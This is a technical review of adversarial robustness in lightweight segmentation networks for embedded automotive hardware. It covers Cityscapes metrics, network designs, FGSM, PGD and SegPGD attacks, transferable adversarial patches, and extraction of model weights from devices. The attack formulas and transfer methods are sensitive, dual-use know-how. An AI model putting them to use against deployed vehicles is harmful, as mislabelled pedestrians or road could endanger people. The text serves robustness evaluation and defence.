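# Adversarial robustness of lightweight and real-time segmentation networks on embedded hardware

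## What compact segmentation networks are and how a perturbation misleads them

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. In a vehicle or a mobile robot, a neural network segments each camera frame, and the planning software uses the result to tell free road from obstacles. The embedded hardware, the small computer built into the machine, has little memory, power and time to spare, so engineers often pick a compact network that has few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or few arithmetic operations and runs in real time.

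Like other neural networks, compact segmentation networks can mislabel large parts of a scene when someone slightly changes the pixel values in a carefully chosen pattern, called an adversarial perturbation. A person comparing the original and altered images may see no difference. A printed patch placed in the scene can also cause errors, and the attacker doesn't need access to the camera's data. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a network's labels stay correct under such interference. Anyone approving a compact network for a car needs to know whether its small size makes it more or less robust.

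### Cityscapes and the mIoU score

Cityscapes is the standard dataset for testing segmentation of road scenes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*) filmed streets in 50 cities, most of them German, from a moving car and chose 5,000 frames for detailed labelling. Each frame is 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high. Annotators outlined every object by hand, which took more than an hour and a half per image on average. When two of them labelled the same 30 images independently, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, so even a very good network is measured against labels that contain some noise.

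The frames are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The Cityscapes team withholds the test labels and scores submissions on its own server. Most attacks need the correct labels, so researchers usually test robustness on the 500 validation images.

Cityscapes has 30 labelled classes, 19 of which count towards the score. According to its *dataset overview*, the scored classes are road and sidewalk; person and rider; car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle; building, wall and fence; pole, traffic sign and traffic light; vegetation and terrain; and sky. No scored class covers a fallen crate or a loose tyre. The team also deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, so a Cityscapes score reflects fair-weather driving among familiar kinds of object.

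The score itself is the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, count the pixels that the network labels correctly as that class (true positives, TP), the pixels it wrongly gives to the class (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class that it misses (false negatives, FN). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and mIoU is the average over classes. Take a toy image of 1,000 pixels: 800 road, 150 car and 50 pedestrian. Suppose the network labels 30 of the pedestrian pixels as road and 10 of the road pixels as car, and gets the rest right.

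| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 790 | 30 | 10 | 790/830 = 0.952 |
| Car | 150 | 10 | 0 | 150/160 = 0.938 |
| Pedestrian | 20 | 0 | 30 | 20/50 = 0.400 |

The mIoU is 0.763. Plain pixel accuracy would be 96%, even though the network has missed more than half of a pedestrian. Averaging over classes reflects this loss better, but only partly. On a real dataset, mIoU sums the counts over all images before dividing, so missing one distant pedestrian completely barely changes the score. Cordts and colleagues recognised this bias towards large objects and added a variant, iIoU, that gives more weight to small instances of people and vehicles.

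In their control experiments, a baseline that ignores the image and gives each pixel position its most common training label scores about 10%. A perfect label map scores 90.7% IoU and 82.8% iIoU after being shrunk by a factor of 8 and enlarged again, and 75.4% and 53.7% at a factor of 32. Coarse output alone therefore lowers scores considerably, mostly on small objects. This matters for compact networks, which save much of their computation by working on coarse maps.

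### Why the on-board chip forces the network to be small

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *ICNet for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on High-Resolution Images*, timed PSPNet, one of the most accurate networks of its day, on a desktop graphics card. One full-size Cityscapes frame took 1,288 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 18 metres.

Embedded boards are slower still. In *ENet*, Paszke, Chaurasia and colleagues (2016) ran SegNet, which has 29.5 million parameters, on NVIDIA's Jetson TX1 module. It took 1,251 milliseconds to process an image of 640 × 360 pixels and ran out of memory at 1,280 × 720. Their own network, with 0.37 million parameters, processed the smaller image in 69 milliseconds, or 14.6 frames per second (fps).

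Newer boards have eased the trade-off between speed and accuracy but not removed it. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation with Optimized RetinaNet Architectures for Embedded Automotive Systems* (2026) compares several backbones on a Jetson Xavier NX. A backbone is the part of a network that turns the image into features before another part assigns classes. With ResNet-50, a common backbone of 25.6 million parameters, the system reaches 76.8% mIoU at 9.4 fps. A custom backbone of 6.8 million parameters reaches 74.1% at 28.9 fps. Most vehicle engineers would give up 2.7 points of accuracy to triple the speed. The even smaller ShuffleNetV2, with 3.5 million parameters, adds only 6 fps and loses another 5 points.

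To see where the savings come from, it helps to look at the cost of one layer. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across a stack of feature maps called channels. With a k × k kernel, c input channels, c′ output channels, an input of h × w positions and a step (stride) of s, Zhao and colleagues put the number of operations at roughly

c′ · c · k² · h · w / s²

Designers of compact networks attack every factor in this product.

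**Early downsampling** reduces h and w, the height and width of the feature maps. Halving both cuts the computation in each later layer to a quarter. Paszke and colleagues shrink the image sharply in the first two blocks of ENet, reasoning that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. They keep only 16 channels in the first block; using 32 did not improve accuracy on Cityscapes. Downsampling still degrades fine edges, and they limited the total reduction because too much hurt accuracy.

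**Narrow layers** reduce c and c′. ENet builds most of its depth from bottlenecks, in which a 1 × 1 convolution reduces the number of channels, a larger kernel processes the result, and another 1 × 1 convolution increases the number again. Each bottleneck is also a **residual block**, which adds the output of its convolutions to its input, so the convolutions only have to supply a correction. Some ENet blocks use dilated convolution, which spreads the kernel's weights apart so that each output draws on a wider area without adding weights. This improved ENet's Cityscapes score by about 4 points.

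**Depthwise-separable convolution** replaces one layer with two smaller ones. An ordinary 3 × 3 convolution from 128 channels to 128 channels has 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights, because every output channel has its own kernel for every input channel. The separable version first filters each channel on its own, with 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights, and then mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, with 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights. Together they have 17,536 weights, about an eighth of the original. On a feature map of 128 × 256 positions, one eighth of a Cityscapes frame in each direction, the number of multiplications falls from 4.8 billion to 0.57 billion. A bottleneck that reduces 128 channels to 32 is about the same size, with 17,408 weights.

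Networks with fewer operations are not always faster. Hong, Pan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Dual-resolution Networks for Real-time and Accurate Semantic Segmentation of Road Scenes* that graphics processors run depthwise-separable layers inefficiently. For example, ResNet-18 needs about six times the operations of MobileNetV2, which is built from separable layers, yet it runs faster on a desktop card. ENet is slowed by its many tiny steps, because launching them and moving data between them takes up a good share of the running time. "Compact" can therefore refer to parameters, operations or milliseconds, and a network may be small by one measure and medium-sized by another. Anyone claiming that small networks are fragile or safe should state which measure they are using.

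### The main families

ENet is a simple example. It has a single path that shrinks the image, processes it, and enlarges the result with a deliberately small decoder. Its parameters take up 0.7 MB as 16-bit numbers, which is small enough to fit in fast on-chip memory. Later networks mostly tried to recover the detail that a single shrinking path loses.

ICNet uses three copies of the image. A deep network produces a rough map from a quarter-size copy, and lighter networks then sharpen it using the half-size and full-size copies. On the validation images, Zhao and colleagues measured 59.6% mIoU in 18 milliseconds with the smallest copy alone, 66.5% in 25 with the half-size copy added, and 67.7% in 33 with all three. Poles, traffic signs and other small regions improved most. Published sizes for ICNet differ widely. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*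 (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) gives 30.1 MB in 32-bit numbers, or about 7.5 million parameters, while Hong and colleagues list 26.5 million. A plot of robustness against size would look rather different depending on which figure it used.

*BiSeNet* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two-branch network, in which one path keeps fine detail, another gathers context, and a later step merges them. The detail path has only three convolutions and keeps its maps at one eighth of the image's height and width. The context path shrinks the image quickly and ends with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image and feeds the average back to every position. As a result, each pixel's label depends a little on every part of the image. The context path alone scores 66.0% on the validation images. Merging in the detail path raises this to 67.4%, and the pooling and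 attention steps, which reweight features using image-wide averages, raise it to 71.4%, so most of the gain comes from context. The smaller version has 5.8 million parameters. A larger one, built on ResNet-18, has 49 million and is still fast, so size only loosely predicts speed.

DDRNet keeps both branches deep and exchanges features between them several times, whereas BiSeNet merges them once near the end. The smallest version, DDRNet-23-slim, has 5.7 million parameters, almost the same number as the small BiSeNet, and scores 9 points higher on the test set.

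Xu, Xiong and Bhattacharyya (2022) argue in *PIDNet* that merging the detail and context branches directly lets context overwhelm detail, so small objects are absorbed into larger neighbours. They illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional toy network of three layers. In the detail branch, an output depends on 7 neighbouring inputs, and the central three account for over 70% of the terms in the sum. In the context branch, where each layer takes larger steps, an output depends on 15 inputs, and the central three account for less than 26%. PIDNet adds a third branch that finds object boundaries, and the merging step gives more weight to detail near them and to context elsewhere.

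| Network | Layout | Speed its authors measured | Cityscapes test mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENet (2016) | single path | 14.6 fps at 640 × 360, Jetson TX1 | 58.3% |
| ICNet (2017) | three image sizes | 30.3 fps at 2,048 × 1,024, Titan X | 69.5% |
| BiSeNet, small version (2018) | two branches | 105.8 fps at 1,536 × 768, Titan XP | 68.4% |
| DDRNet-23-slim (2021) | two branches with repeated exchange | 101.6 fps at 2,048 × 1,024, 2080 Ti | 77.4% |
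| PIDNet-S (2022) | three branches | 93.2 fps | 78.6% |

The speeds are not comparable from row to row. Only ENet's, of the five, was measured on an embedded board. ENet ran nine times faster on a desktop Titan X (135.4 fps) than on the Jetson at the same image size, so a network that reaches 100 fps on a desktop may run much slower in a car.

Designs from 2025 and 2026 mostly recombine these parts. *Golden Cudgel Network for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network with many parallel and stacked convolutions, then folds each group into a single convolution, so the network has fewer parameters in the vehicle than in training. The folding works because convolutions with no non-linear step between them combine into one linear operation. *EGRNet* (Qaseem, Kamal and Aman, 2026) combines separable convolutions, dilated residual blocks and channel attention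 in a network with 0.46 million parameters, which reaches 65.3% on the validation images at half resolution. That is about 7 points above ENet, which is ten years older and has a similar parameter count, though the two scores come from different image sets.

Other segmentation networks work within equally tight computing limits. In *BiSe-Unet*, Hossain and Brattain (2026) apply the two-path idea to medicine. Their network outlines polyps in colonoscopy video at more than 30 fps on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist single-board computer. *When Simplicity Wins* (2026) presents SiConMo, which has 1.7 million parameters and uses 0.6 billion operations per image.

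### How small changes add up

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε is usually written as a fraction of 255. At ε = 4/255, a red value of 120 may move anywhere from 116 to 124. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the permitted images as a ball of radius ε around the original.

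The classic way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It is a white-box attack, which means that the attacker knows the network's weights. Training a network relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the labels get worse, and on its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the image. Write gᵢ for the rate at which the loss rises with pixel value i, and δᵢ for the change to that value. For small changes,

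L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Each term in the sum is largest when δᵢ uses the full budget in the direction of gᵢ: plus ε where gᵢ is positive and minus ε where it is negative. Doing this everywhere gives the attack,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where x is the image, y the correct labels and ∇ₓL the collection of all the gᵢ. The size of each gᵢ drops out, and only its sign matters. In segmentation the loss combines the errors at all pixels, so one pass forward through the network and one pass back produce a perturbation aimed at the whole scene.

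Arnab and colleagues tested perturbation budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 255-point scale. Even 0.25 caused errors in every network they tested, although rounding the image back to whole 8-bit values would erase a change that small. They report that the perturbation becomes visible at about 4 and conspicuous at 32. Attacks that repeat the step, recomputing the gradient each time, usually do more damage than single-step attacks.

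Why should a change of 4 in 255 matter at all? The simplest case is a linear score, s = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Say that a positive score means "pedestrian" and a negative one "road". The attacker shifts every input by ε against the sign of its weight, and each shift lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. Together they lower it by

ε · Σ |wᵢ|

With 10,000 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the sum of absolute weights is 100. Shifting each input by ε = 4/255, or 0.0157 (about 1.6% of its range), therefore moves the score by 1.57. A score that started at +1 falls to −0.57. Under the usual logistic conversion, confidence in "pedestrian" drops from 73% to 36%.

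Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. Suppose all the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each input moves up or down by ε at random. Most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.016, a hundred times less than under the attack. The fact that a network tolerates camera noise is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate an attack.

The shift depends on the magnitudes of the weights as well as their number. If the inputs drop from 10,000 to 2,500 and the weights stay at 0.01, the shift falls to 0.39. But a score with fewer inputs generally needs larger weights to cover the same range. If the mean weight doubles to 0.02, the shift is 0.78. If it quadruples to 0.04, the shift is back at 1.57, as large as in the model with 10,000 inputs.

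The example's weights are a plausible size, since Xu and colleagues report that 92% of the kernel weights in DDRNet-23 have magnitudes below 0.01. However, we can conclude little from individual kernel weights, because in a deep network the gradient at the input takes the place of wᵢ. That gradient comes from multiplying weights across many layers, with normalisation steps rescaling them.

Shrinking a network does not reduce the number of input values an attacker can change, though it may alter how much each change affects the output. A convolution reuses the same weights at every position, so the parameter count does not limit the number of inputs. A full Cityscapes frame has 2,048 × 1,024 × 3, or about 6.3 million, values, which is 17 for every parameter in ENet.

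Making a network smaller could make it more or less robust. A narrow network has fewer channels through which small shifts can accumulate, and perhaps fewer accidental patterns for an attacker to find. But keeping a label the same under every permitted change is harder than labelling the original image correctly, and a small network may not have enough capacity to do both. Arnab and colleagues studied this question because earlier work on small image-classification datasets had found the smallest networks the most vulnerable, which would be a problem for embedded platforms if it also held for segmentation.

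## Deciding what the attacker knows, and whether attacks carry over between networks

The single-step attack FGSM needs the network's weights, the camera image and the correct labels. A real attacker may have none of them. Anyone testing a network therefore starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Depending on the threat model, an attack may remove nearly all of a network's accuracy or reduce it by a fraction of a percentage point.

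### The choices in a threat model

Most published attacks assume digital access, meaning that the attacker edits the pixel values after the camera has recorded them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with placing physical objects in the camera's view. Physical access is the more natural assumption for a car on a public road, because an attacker who can rewrite the camera feed has already broken into the on-board computer and could overwrite the network's output labels instead. Digital access is more plausible for a robot that sends its images to another computer over a wireless link. Digital attacks are still worth running on a car's segmentation network because they show how unstable it is at worst, but a bad result doesn't prove that someone at the roadside could exploit the weakness.

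Whether the attacker knows the weights depends partly on where the developer got them. Xu and colleagues published trained Cityscapes weights for all three sizes of PIDNet online, and Qualcomm offers their PIDNet-S weights ready to run on about twenty of its chips. If a developer ships a downloaded network unchanged, the attacker can download it too. If the developer trains it further on private images, the weights change, but the attacker still has a closely related network to start from.

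Developers who train their own weights have to store them on a device that customers can take apart. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a Chaos Computer Club conference talk, describes taking over Tesla's Autopilot computer by voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error at a chosen moment. The attackers could then extract arbitrary code and user data. The protections they defeated also guard Tesla's machine-learning models.

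Working out the weights from outside the chip is much harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated power analysis, which infers secret numbers from fluctuations in a chip's power use. With noise-free measurements, recovering an encryption key took fewer than ten recordings, while copying an eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000. For ResNet-18, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. Recovering exact weights under realistic conditions is still an open problem, though Qaiss and colleagues add that an approximate copy is far easier to obtain and can be used to compute attacks. Smaller leaks also help attackers. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes an attack that learns a network's layout and image size by timing the device's use of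 shared cache memory. This information made later copying up to 5.8 times more effective.

An attacker will take the easiest route, so the difficulty of power analysis protects the weights only if the device's memory is also secure. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the weights is reasonable for a vandal who prints a patch found online, but not for someone who can buy the product and spend a few months on it. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* therefore advises developers to evaluate on-device models with white-box methods.

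An evaluation should also state the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack tries to cause any error, while a targeted one tries to cause a chosen error, such as relabelling a pedestrian as road. Causing any error is easier, so an untargeted attack is the stricter test of stability. But most of the errors it causes may be on buildings and vegetation, where they have little effect on the planning software. If the concern is a particular accident, the test should target the error that would cause it.

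Finally, the attacker may prepare a perturbation for one image or a single perturbation for all images. FGSM is so quick that malicious software on a fast enough computer could attack each frame separately. A poster can't change as the car approaches, so it needs a universal pattern, which works on images the attacker has never seen.

### Perturbations spread over the image

If the weights are secret, the attacker can still try a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on another network, the surrogate, and using it on the target. Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Image Segmentation on Multiple Lightweight Models*, tried this with two lightweight networks on an embedded device. Perturbations computed for one network did not carry over to the other. A perturbation optimised jointly against both networks made both mislabel most of the pixels in the attacked area.

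The joint attack used the weights of both networks, so it gives little evidence about attacks on a network the attacker has never seen. A common safety idea is to use a second network as a cross-check on the first, but an attacker who has the weights of both can fool them with the same change to the image.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, looked for the conditions under which a single surrogate is enough. One was the number of attack steps, because too many can fit a perturbation so closely to the surrogate that it works less well on other networks. This overfitting began after about five steps on PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, but had not begun after 10,000 on a network with the older VGG backbone. Gu and colleagues attribute the early overfitting to ResNet's residual connections, which VGG lacks.

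The other condition was scale, because segmentation networks differ in the sizes at which they recognise objects, and a pattern fitted to one network's scales may not transfer to another. Gu and colleagues resized the image and its labels by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step. Extra steps then kept improving transfer on both kinds of backbone, so the attacker no longer had to guess when to stop.

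They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.03 of its range, close to 8/255. On Cityscapes, a perturbation computed on PSPNet with ResNet-50 lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101, another large network, from 62.8% to 25.7% without random resizing and to 9.0% with it. Even the 25.7% result favors the attacker, because it comes from the number of steps that worked best on the targets.

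Resizing also affects attacks on a single network. One perturbation reduced a VGG-based network to 1.0% mIoU on full-size images, but only to 50.7% when the network processed the same images at half size. When the attack included random resizing, the half-size score fell to 10.4%. Shrinking the camera frame, as many embedded systems already do, therefore weakens an attack that ignores resizing but helps much less against one that accounts for it.

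*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also improved transfer, by making the perturbation rely less on how the surrogate uses context across the whole scene. Segmentation networks use context to correct local mistakes. For example, a rider makes it easier to recognise the bicycle underneath. Networks differ in how they use context, so a perturbation that exploits one network's use of it may fail on another. SegTrans blanks out the image except for randomly placed rectangles, computes the gradient on several such fragments, and combines the results.

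They tested four segmentation designs on three backbones, including the compact MobileNet, at a budget of 8/255. What they call the attack success rate is the number of mIoU points lost, so subtracting it from the clean score gives the accuracy that remains. Here the surrogate is always PSPNet and the target is always DeepLabV3+, on Cityscapes:

| Surrogate's backbone | Target on MobileNet (clean 61.9%) | Target on ResNet-50 (clean 62.7%) | Target on ResNet-101 (clean 64.1%) |
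|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 1.1% | 12.8% | 19.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 1.8% | 9.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.4% | 10.3% | 1.0% |

When the two networks share a backbone, the target keeps almost no accuracy, even though the rest of the design differs. The target keeps more when the design is the same but the backbone differs. For example, a perturbation from PSPNet on MobileNet leaves PSPNet on ResNet-50 with 12.6%. Knowing which backbone a product uses therefore helps an attacker more than knowing the layers that follow it. One likely reason is that developers often start from the same publicly available backbone weights. The compact MobileNet target kept the most accuracy against the ResNet surrogates, but its scores of 21% and 23% are still too low for driving.

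The choice of attack made a large difference. PSPNet on ResNet-50 scored 60.6% on clean images. A plain repeated-step attack computed on other networks lowered that score by 16 to 20 points, while SegTrans lowered it by 48 to 51. On average, SegTrans beat the best earlier method by 8.55 points. Part of that lead may come from a stronger perturbation. All the methods had the same limit on the change to each pixel value, but SegTrans used more of it. Its mean squared change was more than five times that of the earlier method, going by the image-quality figures that Song and colleagues report.

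Plain attacks can still transfer very badly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) covers a related task, labeling what has changed between two remote-sensing images of the same place. A repeated-step attack succeeded 88.11% of the time on the network it was computed for and 4.43% of the time on the others. The highest rate on another network was 26.59%, when the two networks shared an encoder (the part that corresponds to a backbone).

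### Patches trained on one network or several

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, ran the most direct test on compact networks. Using the Cityscapes training images, they trained one patch for each of six real-time networks and one for SegFormer, a larger transformer-based network. Each patch measures 200 × 200 pixels, or 1.9% of the frame, and sits in the centre. It was trained to cause errors of any kind and to work on all images. They then tested every patch on every network, using the validation images. The scores below are mIoU in per cent, with each network's result against its own patch in bold.

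| Patch trained on | PIDNet-L | PIDNet-M | PIDNet-S | ICNet | BiSeNetV1 | BiSeNetV2 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pattern) | 89.96 | 86.19 | 86.52 | 65.55 | 71.10 | 68.44 | 81.18 |
| PIDNet-L | **79.14** | 86.13 | 86.33 | 65.55 | 71.18 | 68.49 | 81.01 |
| PIDNet-M | 89.82 | **73.16** | 86.29 | 65.48 | 71.20 | 68.46 | 81.05 |
| PIDNet-S | 89.84 | 86.15 | **77.91** | 65.46 | 71.20 | 68.48 | 81.05 |
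| ICNet | 89.93 | 86.16 | 86.48 | **62.04** | 71.15 | 68.49 | 81.09 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 89.94 | 86.13 | 86.42 | 65.53 | **65.05** | 68.44 | 80.97 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 89.92 | 86.16 | 86.48 | 65.53 | 71.17 | **29.91** | 81.11 |
| SegFormer | 89.97 | 86.24 | 86.52 | 65.38 | 71.35 | 68.58 | **44.91** |

Each patch lowered the score of the network it was made for by between 3.5 points (ICNet) and 38.5 points (BiSeNetV2), but lowered no other network's score by more than 0.23 points. Patches made for one PIDNet had almost no effect on the other two, even though the three share a design and differ mainly in size.

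The PIDNet scores in the top row look wrong. Xu and colleagues report validation scores of 78.8%, 79.9% and 80.9% for the small, medium and large versions, but Shekhar and colleagues measured 86.5%, 86.2% and 90.0%, even with a random patch covering part of every image. The choice of weights likely explains the difference. Shekhar and colleagues took their networks from the PIDNet code repository, which offers separate weights for validation and for submission to the test server, and an option to train on the training and validation images together. They don't say which weights they loaded. If they used the test-server weights, the PIDNets had probably already been trained on the images used to score them.

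This would inflate the PIDNet scores, and it might make those networks harder to fool, since a network is usually more confident about images it has trained on. It is therefore risky to conclude from the table that PIDNet is more robust than BiSeNetV2. The finding on transfer is safer because each column compares patches on the same weights, and the patches fail just as clearly on ICNet, the BiSeNets and SegFormer.

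A year later, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, trained a single patch of the same size on two networks, PIDNet-S and SegFormer. They began with SegFormer alone, because transformers are easier to disturb with patches, and then added PIDNet-S. Two very different networks tend to pull the patch in conflicting directions, so they penalised changes on which the two gradients disagreed. They then tested the patch on four networks that had played no part in the training:

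| Target network | Random patch | PIDNet-S patch of Shekhar and colleagues | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.2% | 86.2% | 73.9% |
| PIDNet-L | 90.0% | 89.8% | 75.3% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 70.6% | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.5% | 68.5% | 60.4% |

Patches can transfer between compact networks. The loss is 12 to 15 points on the relatives of PIDNet-S and 6 to 8 points on the unrelated BiSeNets. On PIDNet-L and BiSeNetV1, OmniPatch did more damage than the patches Shekhar and colleagues had trained on those networks, which suggests that their earlier attack was fairly weak.

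The comparison isn't quite fair, because Aggarwal and colleagues used SegFormer to find uncertain areas around poles in each image and placed their patch there, whereas their figures for the older patch match those for a patch in the centre. They found that placement made a difference, so it accounts for some of the gap. The PIDNet scores are again suspiciously high (86.8% for PIDNet-M on clean images). All of these patches were digital, and none was printed and tested on the road.

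Patches designed to cause a specific error transfer only partly between networks. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), such patches succeeded 47% to 60% of the time when transferred between SegFormer and another transformer, SETR, but only 19% to 39% of the time between either of them and the convolutional DeepLabV3.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker may change. A perturbation spread over a full Cityscapes frame can alter about 6.3 million values and acts on every object directly. A 200 × 200 patch has 120,000 values. The attacker can change these by any amount, but causing an error elsewhere in the image depends on how the network passes information between regions. Shekhar and colleagues found that most errors in convolutional networks stayed near the patch. The way information passes between regions is more specific to each network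 than the features a backbone computes at every position, so it makes sense that patches transfer less readily.

Transfer also depends on how much effort the attacker puts into it. Shekhar and colleagues varied the images during training, but they trained each patch on one network and did nothing to discourage it from overfitting to that network. Random resizing, image fragments and a second surrogate each discourage overfitting in a different way, and each improved transfer. Failure to transfer in a simple test is therefore weak evidence that keeping a network's weights secret protects it, because the attacker in the test may not have tried very hard.

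Gu et al. and Song et al. also used large segmentation networks, often with the same few backbones, and neither team tested PIDNet, ICNet or BiSeNet. Attacks that transfer almost completely between two networks with ResNet-50 backbones may not transfer as well between compact networks with custom backbones. Making SegTrans attacks on PIDNet and testing them on BiSeNet would be easy and would help show whether they do.

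### A fleet that runs the same weights

For a manufacturer, the most important transfer is often between vehicles of the same model. If they run the same weights, the attacker doesn't need a transfer attack. Extracting the network from one car gives white-box access to the whole fleet, and a universal patch can affect every car of that model that passes it. Shekhar and colleagues' patches worked on validation images from cities absent from the training images. In their table, patches made with BiSeNetV2's own weights brought it down to 30%, while patches made without them left it at 68%.

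A leak is also hard to repair, because the company must retrain the network, repeat its safety tests and update every vehicle. Retraining may not be enough if the new network keeps the old backbone, since SegTrans perturbations carried over well between networks that shared one.

Running several networks across the fleet would limit the reach of a patch trained on only one. But the manufacturer would have to validate each network separately, and an attacker could train a patch on several at once, as Kang et al. and Aggarwal et al. did. It is more prudent to assume the attacker knows the network's weights when approving it, and to use transfer attacks from public networks as an additional test of what someone could do without access to a car's hardware.

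## Measuring robustness with attacks strong enough to trust

A white-box test gives the tester everything an attacker could know, but it can still make a network look more robust than it is. If an attack leaves a network with 40% mIoU, the worst case is at most 40%, because a better attack might do more damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, since earlier researchers tuned those settings on other networks. They also argue that testing with attacks is useful even if no attacker exists, because attacks search for failures directly, whereas a system that fails on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests.

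The tester has to fix the perturbation budget, choose the attacks, set their steps and restarts, choose the metrics, and check for gradient masking, in that order. With gradient masking, a network appears robust only because the attack's gradients are uninformative. Fixing the budget first prevents the tester from later picking the one that makes the network look best.

### Fixing the budget

Papers on segmentation often use an attack budget of 8/255, which is usually too large for comparing networks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) benchmarked 76 segmentation networks, and almost all failed completely at that budget.

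Under the best current attacks, ordinary networks fail at much smaller perturbations. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports six attacks on a normally trained PSPNet that scored 68.6% on clean Cityscapes images. The most damaging attack cut the score to 5.0% at 0.25/255, 0.1% at 0.5/255 and zero at 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. Smaller budgets still help to rank networks by stability, but they don't correspond to a practical attack.

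Results for two compact networks show what goes wrong when scores get close to zero. Arnab and colleagues attacked ENet and ICNet, which scored 53.4% and 56.5% on clean images, with FGSM and with an iterative version of it:

| Attack | ENet at 1/255 | ICNet at 1/255 | ENet at 8/255 | ICNet at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 31.0% | 35.5% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 22.6% | 30.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

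ICNet performs better under both attacks at a perturbation budget of 1/255. At 8/255, the ranking depends on the attack, and the differences are too small to matter for a vehicle. It is better to test several budgets and report the whole curve.

### Projected gradient descent

The basic iterative attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. Where FGSM takes one large step, PGD takes smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time, because the gradient changes as the image does:

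xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted range. The attack runs as follows:

1. Add random noise within the budget to the original image.
2. Run the network, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
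4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, or outside 0 to 255, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For example, suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, with ε = 4 and α = 2 on the 255-point scale, and the random noise moves it to 119. While its gradient stays positive, the steps raise it to 121, then 123, then 125, which the projection cuts back to 124. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the gradient negative, the next step lowers it to 122.

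A restart runs the attack again from different random noise. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts on individual images from small classification datasets. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were very similar. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better than PGD. However, PGD is much less dependable on segmentation networks.

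### Why segmentation needs its own losses

An attack on a classifier has to change only one label, while a segmentation attack on a full Cityscapes frame tries to change about two million with one perturbation. Plain PGD maximizes the sum of the cross-entropy loss over all pixels. The loss for one pixel is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising the total by lowering p at pixels that are already misclassified.

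Most of the gradient the attack follows comes from pixels it has already flipped. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's score for a pixel's correct class has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. A correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.95 therefore contributes 0.05, while a wrongly labelled one with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99, about twenty times as much.

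Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, gave the two groups separate weights. With Lᵢ for the loss at pixel i and N for the number of pixels, the SegPGD loss is

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ Lᵢ (correct pixels) + λ/N · Σ Lᵢ (wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/2T

at step t of T. In the first step λ is 0 and only correct pixels count. Halfway through, correct pixels count about three times as much as wrong ones, and by the end the two weights are almost equal. Keeping λ at 0 works less well, because pixels that the attack ignores can drift back to their correct labels.

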